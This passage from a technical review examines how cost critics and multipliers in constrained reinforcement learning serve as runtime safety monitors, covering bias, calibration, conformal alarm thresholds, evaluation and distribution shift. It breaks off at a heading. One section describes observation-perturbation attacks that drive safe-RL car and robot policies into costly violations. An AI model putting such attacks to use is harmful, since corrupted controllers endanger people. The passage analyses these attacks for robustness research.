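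$$\frac{4+4+4+6}{4}=4.5.$$

The critic's cost estimate for each of the two actions is unbiased, but the lower of the two estimates is biased downward because choosing it favours underestimates. The chosen action's true cost is still 5. With ten actions instead of two, the lowest estimate falls to 4.002 on average.

Whenever the multiplier is positive, constrained training moves the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost. The Bellman update can make underestimates grow, because each state's estimate becomes part of the training target for earlier states. If every update introduces a bias of −0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99, the total bias can approach $-0.01/(1-0.99)=-1$, which is as large as the full cost of a collision.

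A monitor that uses the same critic is especially prone to this bias. The policy may have chosen the action being evaluated because the critic underestimated its cost. A new critic, fitted to runs of the finished policy, avoids the problem because the policy never optimised against its errors. *BCPPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for rare but high costs, includes an analysis of this kind. It holds 15 trained policies fixed, fits new critics to 70% of the episodes and evaluates them on the other 30%.

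### The measured gap

Wu and colleagues measured the cost critic's bias in a standard Lagrangian method that learns partly from stored data. At points during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted cost and compared that average with the critic's estimate. On two simulated tasks, the critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policy often exceeded its cost limit.

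Old data can't be the whole explanation. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that learn from fresh runs of the current policy: the control-theory method of Stooke and colleagues, and Constrained Policy Optimization, which restricts how far each update can change the policy. They estimated each true value from 1,000 episodes and found that both methods consistently and significantly underestimated the true values across several environments. Their benchmarks are hazard-avoidance and speed-limit tasks like those Spoor and colleagues used.

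Both studies plot the gap over training and describe its direction, but don't give its size in numbers. They also track an average gap, which can hide errors that matter for monitoring. If half of all states have a true cost of 0 and half have a true cost of 0.4, a critic that outputs 0.2 for every state has an average gap of zero but can't tell the two groups apart.

Gao and colleagues argue that underestimating costs causes the constraint violations seen in training, because dangerous states with high rewards look safe and the agent returns to them. The violations do occur while the estimates are too low, but this doesn't prove that underestimation causes them, because a policy that keeps visiting dangerous states also makes costs harder for the critic to predict.

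### Errors after training in a simulator

*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that searches a tree of possible action sequences. A critic trained beforehand in a detailed simulator forecasts the cost of each branch, and the planner cuts off branches whose forecast cost exceeds the limit.

If the critic overestimates a branch's cost, the planner discards a safe option and becomes too cautious. If it underestimates the cost, the planner may follow the branch and break the limit. During training, the simulator records the real cost, and the next version of the critic learns from it. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that repeating this process removes the underestimates until the planner stays within the limit. Overestimates can survive because the planner gathers little evidence about branches it never follows.

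This correction works only for costs that the simulator reproduces. In one test, a simulated rover collects valuable rocks and incurs a cost of 1 each time it inspects one with a sensor. Parthasarathy and colleagues trained critics in simulators that overstated the sensor's accuracy. When the largest error was 32.5%, the critic learned to rely too heavily on the sensor's readings and the rover exceeded its cost limit. The rover behaved more safely when the largest error was 11.7%.

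Another test had a smaller mismatch, with wind pushing the agent off course with a probability of 0.25 in the critic's simulator and 0.3 in deployment, and the agent never entered an unsafe square. Both tests used small grid worlds and known kinds of error, so the results give little idea of how wrong a simulator can be before a vehicle's critic fails.

### Ranking and calibration

Wu and colleagues explain why cost estimates have to be more accurate than reward estimates during training. Reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly for the policy to improve. But the update to the multiplier λ compares the estimated cost with a fixed budget, so a small error can push λ in the wrong direction.

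Underestimated costs are less of a problem for a monitor, because an engineer can choose its threshold after training. If a critic outputs half the true cost in every state, halving the threshold gives the same alarms as an accurate critic would. Errors that vary between states are worse. If a dangerous state has a true cost of 0.6, a safer one has a true cost of 0.3, and the critic predicts 0.3 for both, no threshold can separate them. Gao and colleagues' argument concerns these uneven errors, since they expect underestimation to do most of its damage in high-cost regions.

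Ranking and calibration therefore need separate measures. A common measure of ranking is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For calibration, testers can draw a reliability curve or compute the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for no harm). A lower Brier score is better, but it improves with better ranking as well as better calibration.

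Suppose that 10 out of 100 states lead to harm, and compare two critics.

| Critic | Forecast in the 10 harmful states | Forecast in the 90 harmless states | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0925 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.0900 |

Critic A scores harmful states 0.04 and safe states 0.02, so it is a perfect alarm with a threshold of 0.03, although its scores are badly wrong as probabilities. Critic B gives every state a 10% chance of harm. This is perfectly calibrated, since harm follows 10% of the time, but it is useless as an alarm because every state gets the same score. B still has a slightly better Brier score than A. An engineer could repair A by using fresh runs to map scores of 0.04 to 1 and 0.02 to 0, but the same procedure can't help B because it has no differences in score to work with.

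For a discounted critic, the reliability curve should compare forecasts with the discounted costs that followed. A brief search found no such curve, calibration error or Brier score for a cost critic. The nearest match was *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026), which uses the Brier score for a critic that predicts whether a language-model agent will succeed at its task. Its training method gives that critic less influence when the score is poor. Designers of cost critics could use the same approach, but the result is not evidence about how well cost critics predict harm.

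### Using several critics

A common remedy for underestimation is to train several critics and act on a high estimate, such as the maximum. This offsets the tendency to pick actions with low estimates, but the two effects rarely cancel exactly. The table extends the earlier example, with a true cost of 5 for every action and independent errors of ±1. The program takes the highest estimate for each action, then chooses the action with the lowest result.

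| Actions to choose from | One critic | Highest of two | Highest of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.50 | 5.13 | 5.76 |
| 4 | 4.13 | 4.63 | 5.54 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 5.05 |

With two critics, the same rule overestimates the cost when there are two actions and underestimates it when there are ten. Real critics also tend to make similar mistakes, which weakens the correction. Gao and colleagues used the higher of two critics' estimates on two navigation tasks and found that this reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

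Wu and colleagues use an upper confidence bound, which is the average of the critics' outputs plus $k$ times their standard deviation. If four critics output 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the bound is 0.25 at $k=0.5$ and 0.4 at $k=2$. Replacing the plain estimate with this bound made policies exceed their limits less often, but a large $k$ also reduced their reward.

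Wu and colleagues combined their upper bound on cost with a quadratic penalty like that of Zhang and colleagues, which made training more stable. As data accumulated, the critics came to agree and the bound fell towards the true cost, improving its average accuracy. In a button-pressing task, however, the bound did not overestimate the cost early in training. Wu and colleagues attribute this to costs being rare in that task. This matters for a monitor because serious harm is usually rare too.

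Critics can agree and still be wrong. Wu and colleagues' critics share a design and a dataset and differ only in their starting weights. If the data contain no example of a hazard, they may all output 0.05 for it, which makes the upper bound 0.05 as well.

*BCPPO* tested whether disagreement among cost critics predicts their error. Across seven policies, disagreement flagged decisions associated with the constraint boundary well, with an average AUC of 0.868. But it was almost unrelated to the size of the critics' errors, with a rank correlation of −0.03 and an AUC of 0.52 for finding the worst 10% of errors. Adding disagreement to a cost forecast may therefore improve an alarm by raising scores near the boundary, but there is little reason to expect the new score to be closer to the true cost.

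Designs also differ in how they handle disagreement among cost critics. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks actions during deployment using the highest estimate from four critics, so an action looks more dangerous when the critics disagree. The paper presents this rule as a heuristic. The critics' prediction errors were largest on a running task, where the system was also more conservative.

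The C-MCTS planner ignores its critics and keeps a branch open when their disagreement exceeds a set level. With a strict level of 0.1, the planner ignored most forecasts and exceeded its cost limit. With a level of 0.5, it stayed within the limit and had far fewer violations. For a safety monitor, allowing actions when the critics disagree is the riskier default, because the critics are likely to disagree where they have little data.

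### Deliberate pessimism and intrinsic costs

Other methods raise the forecast itself. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure so that the agent explores more carefully. This suits an agent that is still learning, but it deliberately sacrifices calibration. In a runtime monitor, adding 0.2 to every forecast has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold by 0.2. The monitor catches more dangers and raises more false alarms, but its ranking of states stays the same. Overestimation improves the ranking only if it raises the forecasts for dangerous states more than those for safe ones.

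Gao and colleagues try to do this with an intrinsic cost, an extra training cost for states that resemble past violations. The program stores unsafe states in a memory, in compressed form. It then compares each new state with its ten nearest neighbours there:

$$c^I=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}},\qquad \xi=0.001,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the distance to neighbour $i$. If all ten squared distances are 0.001, the intrinsic cost is 2.24 before rescaling. If they are 0.1, it is 0.31.

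The program adds $\beta c^I$ to the ordinary cost when it trains the critic. It raises the weight β when the critic's estimate is below the cost observed in sampled runs, and lowers β when the estimate is above it. A further factor shrinks β towards zero as training continues, so the critic's estimate should end up close to the true cost instead of staying too high.

In the experiments, the gap between estimated and true cost approached zero, and the policies exceeded their limits less often than those from the original methods. Gao and colleagues also replaced the intrinsic cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15. Returns fell, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. Raising the cost estimate by a constant was therefore not enough, and where the extra cost is added seems to matter.

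Of these repairs, the intrinsic cost is the most likely to improve calibration, because it corrects the critic against observed outcomes. However, the evidence for this is an average gap, measured on the training tasks. The memory could also cause false alarms, because its danger estimate depends on distance from stored violations. A robot backing away from a hazard may be in nearly the same position as in a stored violation, and differ only in its direction of travel. Gao and colleagues report returns and constraint costs for their policies, but not how often the critic predicted high cost in states where no harm followed.

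## Setting and testing the alarm threshold

The same procedure can turn a cost critic, a state-wise multiplier or a solver multiplier into an alarm. An engineer records the signal during runs in which nothing goes wrong and sets the threshold above almost all recorded values. The runs must be suitable, and the engineer must count false alarms per run, not per reading.

### Holding out whole trajectories

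A trajectory is the full record of one run. Engineers should set the threshold using new trajectories from the finished policy, because a critic tends to look more accurate than it really is on the data it was trained on. Each trajectory must also go entirely into either the calibration set or the test set. If individual steps are split between the sets at random, most test steps will have a near-copy in the calibration set from a fraction of a second earlier, and the test will overstate the monitor's accuracy.

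In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict the failures of robots that act on camera images and written instructions. They use 65% of the episodes from familiar tasks to train the network, 15% to select its best version, 10% to set the threshold and 10% to test the result. They also keep some tasks out of training altogether for a second test.

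During calibration runs, the robot should carry on when the signal is high, so that the engineer can see whether the run was safe.

### The conformal threshold

Conformal calibration sets a threshold with a proven limit on false alarms. Suppose an engineer has 99 safe trajectories and will tolerate a false alarm in 5% of safe trajectories. The engineer takes the highest score from each trajectory, sorts the 99 values and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. The alarm then sounds whenever the score exceeds this threshold.

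To see why this works, add the highest score of one new safe run to the other 99. If the new run resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It sets off the alarm only from the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. For $n$ trajectories and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the value with rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil .$$

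*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Jing, Hsu et al., 2026) proves this for a monitor that checks an image generator for signs that it is about to copy a training picture. The proof requires the scoring function to be fixed before calibration and assumes that the old and new trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution.

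The "+1" in the formula matters when data are scarce. With 20 trajectories, the ordinary 95% quantile is the 19th smallest value, and a new safe run exceeds it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. The correction raises the threshold to the 20th smallest value, which lowers that probability to 1/21, or 4.8%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, leaves out the correction and therefore treats its false-alarm level as approximate. With fewer than 19 trajectories, the corrected rank for a 5% target exceeds the number of values, so the threshold is infinite and the alarm never sounds.

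The 5% limit is also an average over all the sets of 99 trajectories the engineer might have collected. For any one set, the actual false-alarm rate has a 90% chance of being between about 2% and 9%, and almost a 50% chance of being above 5%. With 999 trajectories, the 90% range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A conformal threshold limits false alarms but not misses. If a signal were pure noise, the procedure would still give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the alarm would sound in only 5% of harmful runs. With a single frozen multiplier, the threshold equals the multiplier's only value, so the alarm never sounds and the monitor meets its false-alarm target while missing every harmful run.

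The limit also depends on future runs resembling the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour among the things that can break this assumption. A longer run also gives the score more chances to reach a high value, so a threshold calibrated on one-minute runs offers no guarantee for a robot that works all day.

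The monitor can also change future runs. If it does nothing until its first alarm, the limit still covers that alarm, because the run up to then is the same as it would have been without a monitor. The limit doesn't cover later alarms in the same run, since the robot has already braked or changed course. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges a related problem, that a controller that switches between an ordinary policy and a safe one can switch differently in deployment than it did during calibration.

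### Why thresholds for single steps mislead

It may seem simpler to pool the steps of all the safe runs and choose a threshold that only 1% of them exceed. But a monitor that checks 200 steps has 200 chances to raise a false alarm. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 0.87.$$

If false alarms were independent across steps, a 1% false-alarm rate per step would give a 200-step run an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Real scores change gradually, so false alarms cluster and the chance is usually lower, but the per-step rate alone isn't enough to calculate how much lower.

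One safe correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the target false-alarm rate by the number of steps. For a 5% target over 200 steps, each step's rate can be at most 0.025%. Setting a separate threshold that strict for each step takes at least 3,999 safe trajectories, while setting a single threshold from the trajectories' highest scores takes 19.

Jing and colleagues compared the two approaches on an 18-step process with a target false-alarm rate of 5%. Bonferroni needed at least 359 calibration trajectories and raised false alarms in about 2% of harmless cases, compared with 4% to 5% for the highest-score method. Both detected over 99% of the copied images, but the highest-score method raised its alarms earlier, and much earlier for one of the two signals tested.

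A single threshold has a drawback when a signal normally peaks at some point in the task, such as when a robot arm reaches into a shelf, because that routine peak sets the threshold for the whole run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) addresses this with a threshold that varies over time. It uses some successful runs to measure the average score and its usual spread at each step, then applies the conformal method to the largest deviation from that average in each of the other runs. This requires runs that follow a similar timetable, which is more plausible for a factory arm than for a car in traffic.

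### Limiting misses

An engineer who wants to limit misses needs harmful trajectories. Given 99 of them, the engineer can record each one's highest score and set the alarm to sound at or above the 5th smallest of these. A new harmful trajectory then has at most a 5% chance of staying below the threshold. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets its intervention threshold in a similar way, from action sequences that caused a robot to spill something. Setting the threshold from harmful trajectories alone does not limit false alarms.

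Repeated checks make false alarms more likely but can't add misses, because each check is another chance to detect the danger. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) uses this fact to avoid correcting for repeated checks. The paper's system steers a simulated aircraft along a runway, using a neural network to estimate its position and heading from a camera. When the monitor raises an alarm, the aircraft brakes to a stop.

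They define a fault as an error of more than 7 degrees in heading or 1.3 metres in position. From each calibration run that contains a fault, they take the monitor's score at the first faulty step only. That gives one score per run, and ordinary conformal methods apply. If the alarm would sound at that step, the aircraft is safe, and an earlier alarm does no harm to safety. The chance of a miss is at most

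$$\delta+\frac{1}{m+1},$$

where $\delta$ is the chosen tolerance and $m$ is the number of calibration runs with a fault. A total limit of 5% therefore requires at least 20 such runs.

Sinha and colleagues trained the camera network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested the aircraft in conditions that included rain, snow and darkness. The monitor's signal was an out-of-distribution score, not a critic or a multiplier. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900. The miss rate stayed within the limit at every tolerance, and the false-alarm rate was near zero for tolerances as low as 5%. At a tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and over 80% of the aircraft that the monitor stopped would have left the runway without it.

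The remaining stops were unnecessary, even though the false-alarm rate was near zero. Sinha and colleagues counted an alarm as false only if the run had no camera fault, and some faults would not have taken the aircraft off the runway.

The same method could work for a cost critic. The engineer would take each harmful run, find the critic's highest output up to the last moment when braking could still help, and set the threshold from those values. Getting enough harmful runs is difficult, and for most real systems it requires a simulator.

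Podolinsky and colleagues' procedure looks for thresholds that, with 90% confidence, keep false alarms below one target and timely detections above another. If it finds none, it sets no threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments on simulated robots, depending on the target. Where the procedure did set a threshold, both targets held on familiar tasks. A conformal threshold based on highest scores met its false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of experiments. This is consistent with the theory, because a limit that holds on average can still be exceeded in many individual experiments. An engineer who will deploy one monitor with one threshold has good reason to prefer the stricter guarantee, even though the procedure sometimes returns no threshold.

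### Betting against a safety certificate

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that handles repeated checks without calibration runs. The monitor tests a barrier certificate, a function $B$ of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never rises from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of $B$ at the start. A perfect cost critic would meet these conditions if it had no discount and a cost of 1 for a failure that ends the episode, so the monitor could in principle test such a critic too.

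The monitor behaves like a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that $B$ will rise:

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\Big(1+b_t\big(B(x_{t+1})-B(x_t)\big)\Big),\qquad M_0=1.$$

Here $M_t$ is the gambler's money and $b_t$ is the size of the bet, which depends only on what has already happened. The bet can't exceed $1/B(x_t)$, so the gambler never goes into debt. If the certificate is valid, $B$ doesn't rise on average, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For a 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm, the alarm sounds at 20 units. The limit covers the whole run, however often the monitor checks.

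With the largest allowed bet, the money grows in proportion to $B$. If $B$ climbs from 0.02 to 0.4, the money reaches 20 and the alarm sounds. If $B$ starts at 0.2, $B$ would have to reach 4 to trigger the alarm, far above the value of 1 that marks unsafe states. Cao and colleagues therefore increase the bet when $B$ has recently been rising and drop it to zero when $B$ has recently been falling, which preserves the money.

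They tested both strategies with a 5% limit, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. On two systems with valid certificates, the adaptive monitor's false-alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any starting state. On two systems with invalid certificates, its alarm rate exceeded 5% from 82% of starting states on one and 79% on the other. The largest-bet strategy's alarm rate exceeded 5% from only 18% and 24% of starting states.

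An alarm from this monitor is evidence that the certificate is wrong, not necessarily that the system is in danger. In one of the systems with an invalid certificate, the alarm sounded in 47% of runs, but none of them reached an unsafe state. Harm may also occur without an alarm, because a valid certificate that starts at 0.1 allows up to a 10% chance of it.

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm locked when the alarm sounded. It left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without this response and in 19 with it. In many of the missed cases, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up. No alarm sounded in 30 fault-free runs.

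This test used a lower alarm threshold early in the run, which raised the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, 40 of the 180 runs were unsafe.

The false-alarm limit applies to one episode at a time, because the money resets to 1 at the start of each. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 episodes below 5%, each episode could have a limit of 0.05%. The alarm would then sound only at 2,000 units and catch fewer invalid certificates.

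### How often an alarm is right

Operators usually care less about the false-alarm rate than about the share of alarms that are right, which also depends on how common danger is. If $r$ is the share of dangerous episodes, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{rD}{rD+(1-r)F}.$$

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 69% of dangerous episodes and raises false alarms on 10% of safe ones, the rates Chahine and colleagues reported for solver multipliers. In 100,000 episodes, 100 are dangerous and the monitor catches 69 of them. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, so only 69 of its 10,059 alarms, about 0.7%, are correct.

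In the test that produced those rates, about 15% of the scenarios ended in a collision that braking could have prevented. With danger that common, about 56% of alarms would be right. A monitor can therefore look reliable in a test full of accidents, yet more than 99% of its alarms can be false on ordinary roads. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their alarms are right, depending on the false-alarm target. With targets of 10% or more, such figures are possible only if at least one episode in eight fails.

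If one episode in 1,000 is dangerous, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be correct. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires around 1,450 safe trajectories.

Whether a low share of correct alarms is acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. The monitor in the example raises about 145 false alarms for every danger it catches. An operator may accept that if each alarm slows the system down for two seconds, but a person who is called for every alarm will probably stop paying attention.

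Calibrated probabilities would let operators judge each alarm separately. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) prove that the policy's value function is the forecast of success during an episode with the best possible Brier score. They trained forecasts for robot policies with updates like those used to train critics, and these forecasts scored better than conventionally trained ones. This is encouraging for cost critics, although the forecasts were of task success, not harm. A forecast calibrated where accidents were much more common than in deployment will still overstate the risk.

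### A fair test

To compare two signals, testers should set both to the same target false-alarm rate, because any signal can detect more if it is allowed more false alarms. They should measure the rate again on the test runs, since it can differ from the target. If one of the signals is a group of detectors that sounds an alarm when any member does, the target should apply to the whole group.

The competitors should include the strongest alternatives that need little compute. For a multiplier, these are the cost critic from the same training run and the distance to the nearest hazard. Podolinsky and colleagues, for example, compared their network with a simple score that measures whether the robot's internal state is closer to past failures or past successes. The simple score beat the network in four of six settings on familiar tasks, but lost in all six on unfamiliar tasks. Testing against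 only weak competitors, or on only familiar tasks, would have led to a different conclusion.

Testers should fix every threshold before they open the test data, as Chahine and colleagues did. Testers also need enough harmful runs to estimate the detection rate well. If a monitor catches 14 dangers out of 20, its measured detection rate is 70%, but the true rate could easily be from 48% to 85%.

An alarm should count as a detection only if it leaves enough time for a response to work. Podolinsky and colleagues count alarms up to the moment when the failure becomes apparent, which is stricter than counting any alarm during a failed run. This rule is still lenient for a vehicle, which needs time to stop. The deadline should depend on how long the response takes, so an automatic brake and a human driver need separate tests.

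Finally, testers should rerun the same situations with and without the response. Cao and colleagues did this with identical starting states and random seeds, so the drop from 83 unsafe runs to 19 is convincing evidence that the stops helped. However, the alarm stopped the arm in 137 of the 180 runs, and at least 54 of those would have stayed inside the workspace anyway. A locked arm can't go far, so stopping it at random moments would have prevented some exits too. A third set of runs, with the same number of stops at random times, would show how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing.

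### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for the results of such reruns. Each run gets a safety score $S$ and a mission score $M$, and the measures compare average scores:

$$\text{safety gain}=S_{\text{monitor}}-S_{\text{none}},$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=S_{\text{ideal}}-S_{\text{monitor}},$$

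$$\text{availability cost}=M_{\text{none}}-M_{\text{monitor}}.$$

"Ideal" means the same system with no errors to monitor. Safety gain plus residual hazard always equals the hazard of the unmonitored system.

Suppose a warehouse robot attempts 1,000 delivery runs in simulation. Without a monitor, 20 end in a collision and 980 succeed. A run scores 1 for safety if it has no collision and 1 for the mission if the parcel arrives. When the alarm sounds, the robot stops for the rest of the run.

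With a low threshold, the alarm sounds in 14 of the 20 dangerous runs, but only 12 of those alarms come in time to prevent the collision. The monitor also stops the robot in 49 safe runs, and in one of them a trolley hits the stationary robot. With a high threshold, the monitor prevents 9 collisions, stops the robot in 10 safe runs, and causes no collisions.

| | No monitor | Low threshold | High threshold |
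|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Deliveries | 980 | 931 | 970 |
| Safety gain | – | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Residual hazard | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| Availability cost | – | 0.049 | 0.010 |

The low threshold has a detection rate of 70%, but it reduces collisions by only 55%. Compared with the high threshold, it avoids two more collisions and loses 39 more deliveries. It is the better choice only if a collision is worse than about 20 failed deliveries, which is for the warehouse's managers to decide.

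Guerin and colleagues use a simulated car that brakes for pedestrians to show how much the scoring method matters. They ran the car 53 times with disturbances such as smoke and sun glare, and scored the same monitor in two ways.

| What the scores measured | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

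The first evaluation scored the monitor's errors on each camera frame separately, so a false alarm affected only one frame. By this measure, the monitor caught most problems with little disruption. In the simulation, a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of a 220-frame run. There, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%.

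## What happens when deployment differs from training

A threshold keeps its false-alarm rate only while conditions resemble those of the calibration runs. When conditions change, the signal itself can also become inaccurate. A neural network outputs a number for any input, even one unlike all its training data, and nothing in the number shows that the data don't support it. If a wrong number falls in the normal range, the monitor raises no alarm.

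The car in the earlier example needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. Its cost critic and multiplier network each take distance to the obstacle and speed as inputs. In training, both learned to output low values for 15 metres at 10 m/s.

| Change | Inputs to the networks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 m, 10 m/s | The car stops with 5 m to spare |
| The obstacle is 8 m away, but the sensor reads 15 m | 15 m, 10 m/s | Crash |
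| Rain halves the braking power | 15 m, 10 m/s | The car needs 20 m and crashes |
| A new policy brakes only in the last 8 m | 15 m, 10 m/s | Crash |
| A standing passenger falls when the car brakes | 15 m, 10 m/s | The car stops, but the passenger is hurt |
| The car is going much faster than it ever did in training | 15 m, 30 m/s | The car needs 90 m and crashes |

In every row except the last, the networks receive the same inputs, so they must give the same low outputs. More training under the original conditions wouldn't help. In the last row, the outputs could be high or low, depending on how the networks extrapolate. A single frozen multiplier stays the same in every row. One that the car keeps updating would rise after a crash, but not after the passenger's fall, which adds no cost.

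### Corrupted observations

Small errors in what a policy observes can cause a lot of harm. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, attacked policies trained with the multiplier update of Stooke and colleagues. In one task, a simulated car earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing them or speeding. An attack that changed each observed quantity by at most 0.05 raised the average cost per episode from 0.16 to 184.

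The car's reward also rose, from 561 to 625, because breaking the speed limit earns more reward. An operator who watched only the reward would have thought the car was doing better. An attack designed to maximise reward caused about the same cost on this task, and it increased the reward on four of the six tasks tested.

The attack that maximises cost uses a critic. For a true state $s$, it looks for the false observation

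$$\tilde s=\arg\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s)}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big],$$

which leads the policy to the costliest action it can provoke. The critic in this formula evaluates the action at the true state. A monitor on board the car receives only $\tilde s$, so it reads $Q_C(\tilde s,a)$, and the action may be perfectly sensible for the state the car appears to be in. A monitor with its own reliable sensor could use the same critic and recognise the action as dangerous.

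Liu and colleagues tested policies rather than monitors, but one of their comparisons suggests that the cost critic's value indicates danger when the critic receives the true state. An older attack, which pushes the policy's actions as far as possible from normal at every step, caused few violations. It became stronger when the attacker used it only in states where the critic's value exceeded a threshold, apparently because a wrong move in those states is dangerous.

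Training on noisy observations doesn't necessarily protect the policy from attack. After training with random noise, the car's cost under attack was still 184. Training against the cost-maximising attack reduced it to zero, but the car's reward without an attack fell by about 10%, and by 40% on a task where the car drives in circles.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both of Liu and colleagues' attacks as baselines, and its attacker again has access to the victim's critics. Keeping the critic secret may not be enough to prevent an attack. The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) uses a stand-in for the policy and learns the constraint and the dynamics from recorded demonstrations.

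The same paper notes that total cost can understate the damage. Suppose a robot normally breaks a limit on 10% of 1,000 steps, for a cost of 100. Under attack, it falls over after 100 steps, having broken the limit on half of them, for a cost of 50. The paper therefore also reports violations per step. A critic trained on total cost can understate the damage in the same way.

### Altered dynamics

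If an action has different consequences in deployment than in training, a critic's forecast can be wrong even when every sensor works. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with simulated diabetes patients. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals to try to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The researchers trained eight constrained algorithms, each on a single patient per age group and type of diabetes, and tested the policies on nine others.

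With the ordinary multiplier method, time in the target range fell from 85.3% on the training patients to 75.2% on the new ones, and a clinical risk index rose from 4.07 to 6.23. Time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points with six other algorithms. The eighth algorithm did badly on all patients, keeping them in range less than 40% of the time.

The agent can't observe how sensitive a patient is to insulin. Two patients may have the same glucose readings, recent meals and active insulin, but a dose that suits one may lower the other's glucose to a dangerous level. A critic or multiplier network with only these inputs gives both patients the same value. The experiment measured only the policies' performance, so it doesn't show how large the critics' errors were.

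To improve safety, Kwon, Lamp and Feng added a separate model that forecasts glucose and adapts to each patient using recent data. Their program makes the policy less likely to choose a dose if the model predicts glucose below 80, which leaves a margin of 10 for forecasting errors. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, this raised the ordinary multiplier method's time in range by 14 points, to 93%. For those without pumps, the gain was only 4 points and glucose became more variable. An unannounced meal can also make the forecast wrong.

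Giving the networks the changed dynamics as input removes the ambiguity, but they may still have to extrapolate. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) varied gravity, friction, mass and two other parameters in robot simulations. The parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training and from 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the test, which also had more obstacles. Six existing methods received the true parameters as inputs. Two kept costs low but earned little reward, and the other four were sensitive to the change. One of those four, which uses a cost critic to correct unsafe actions, had already done poorly in training.

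The paper's own method doesn't receive the parameters. It estimates the dynamics from recent movements, predicts the next state for each candidate action, and requires a larger safety margin when its recent predictions have been wrong. Unlike a frozen critic, it responds when the robot stops behaving as expected. However, it usually predicts only one or two steps ahead, so it can't give much warning.

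Training under varied dynamics also helps. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every method kept a simulated running robot safe in training, and the one trained with perturbed dynamics stayed safe in a perturbed test. The perturbation level was 1.5 in the test and 2.0 in training, so the result doesn't show what happens when changes exceed those in training. Solver multipliers depend less on training conditions because the controller recalculates them at every step. In Chahine and colleagues' tests, late measurements affected these multipliers more than changes to the car did.

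### A changed policy

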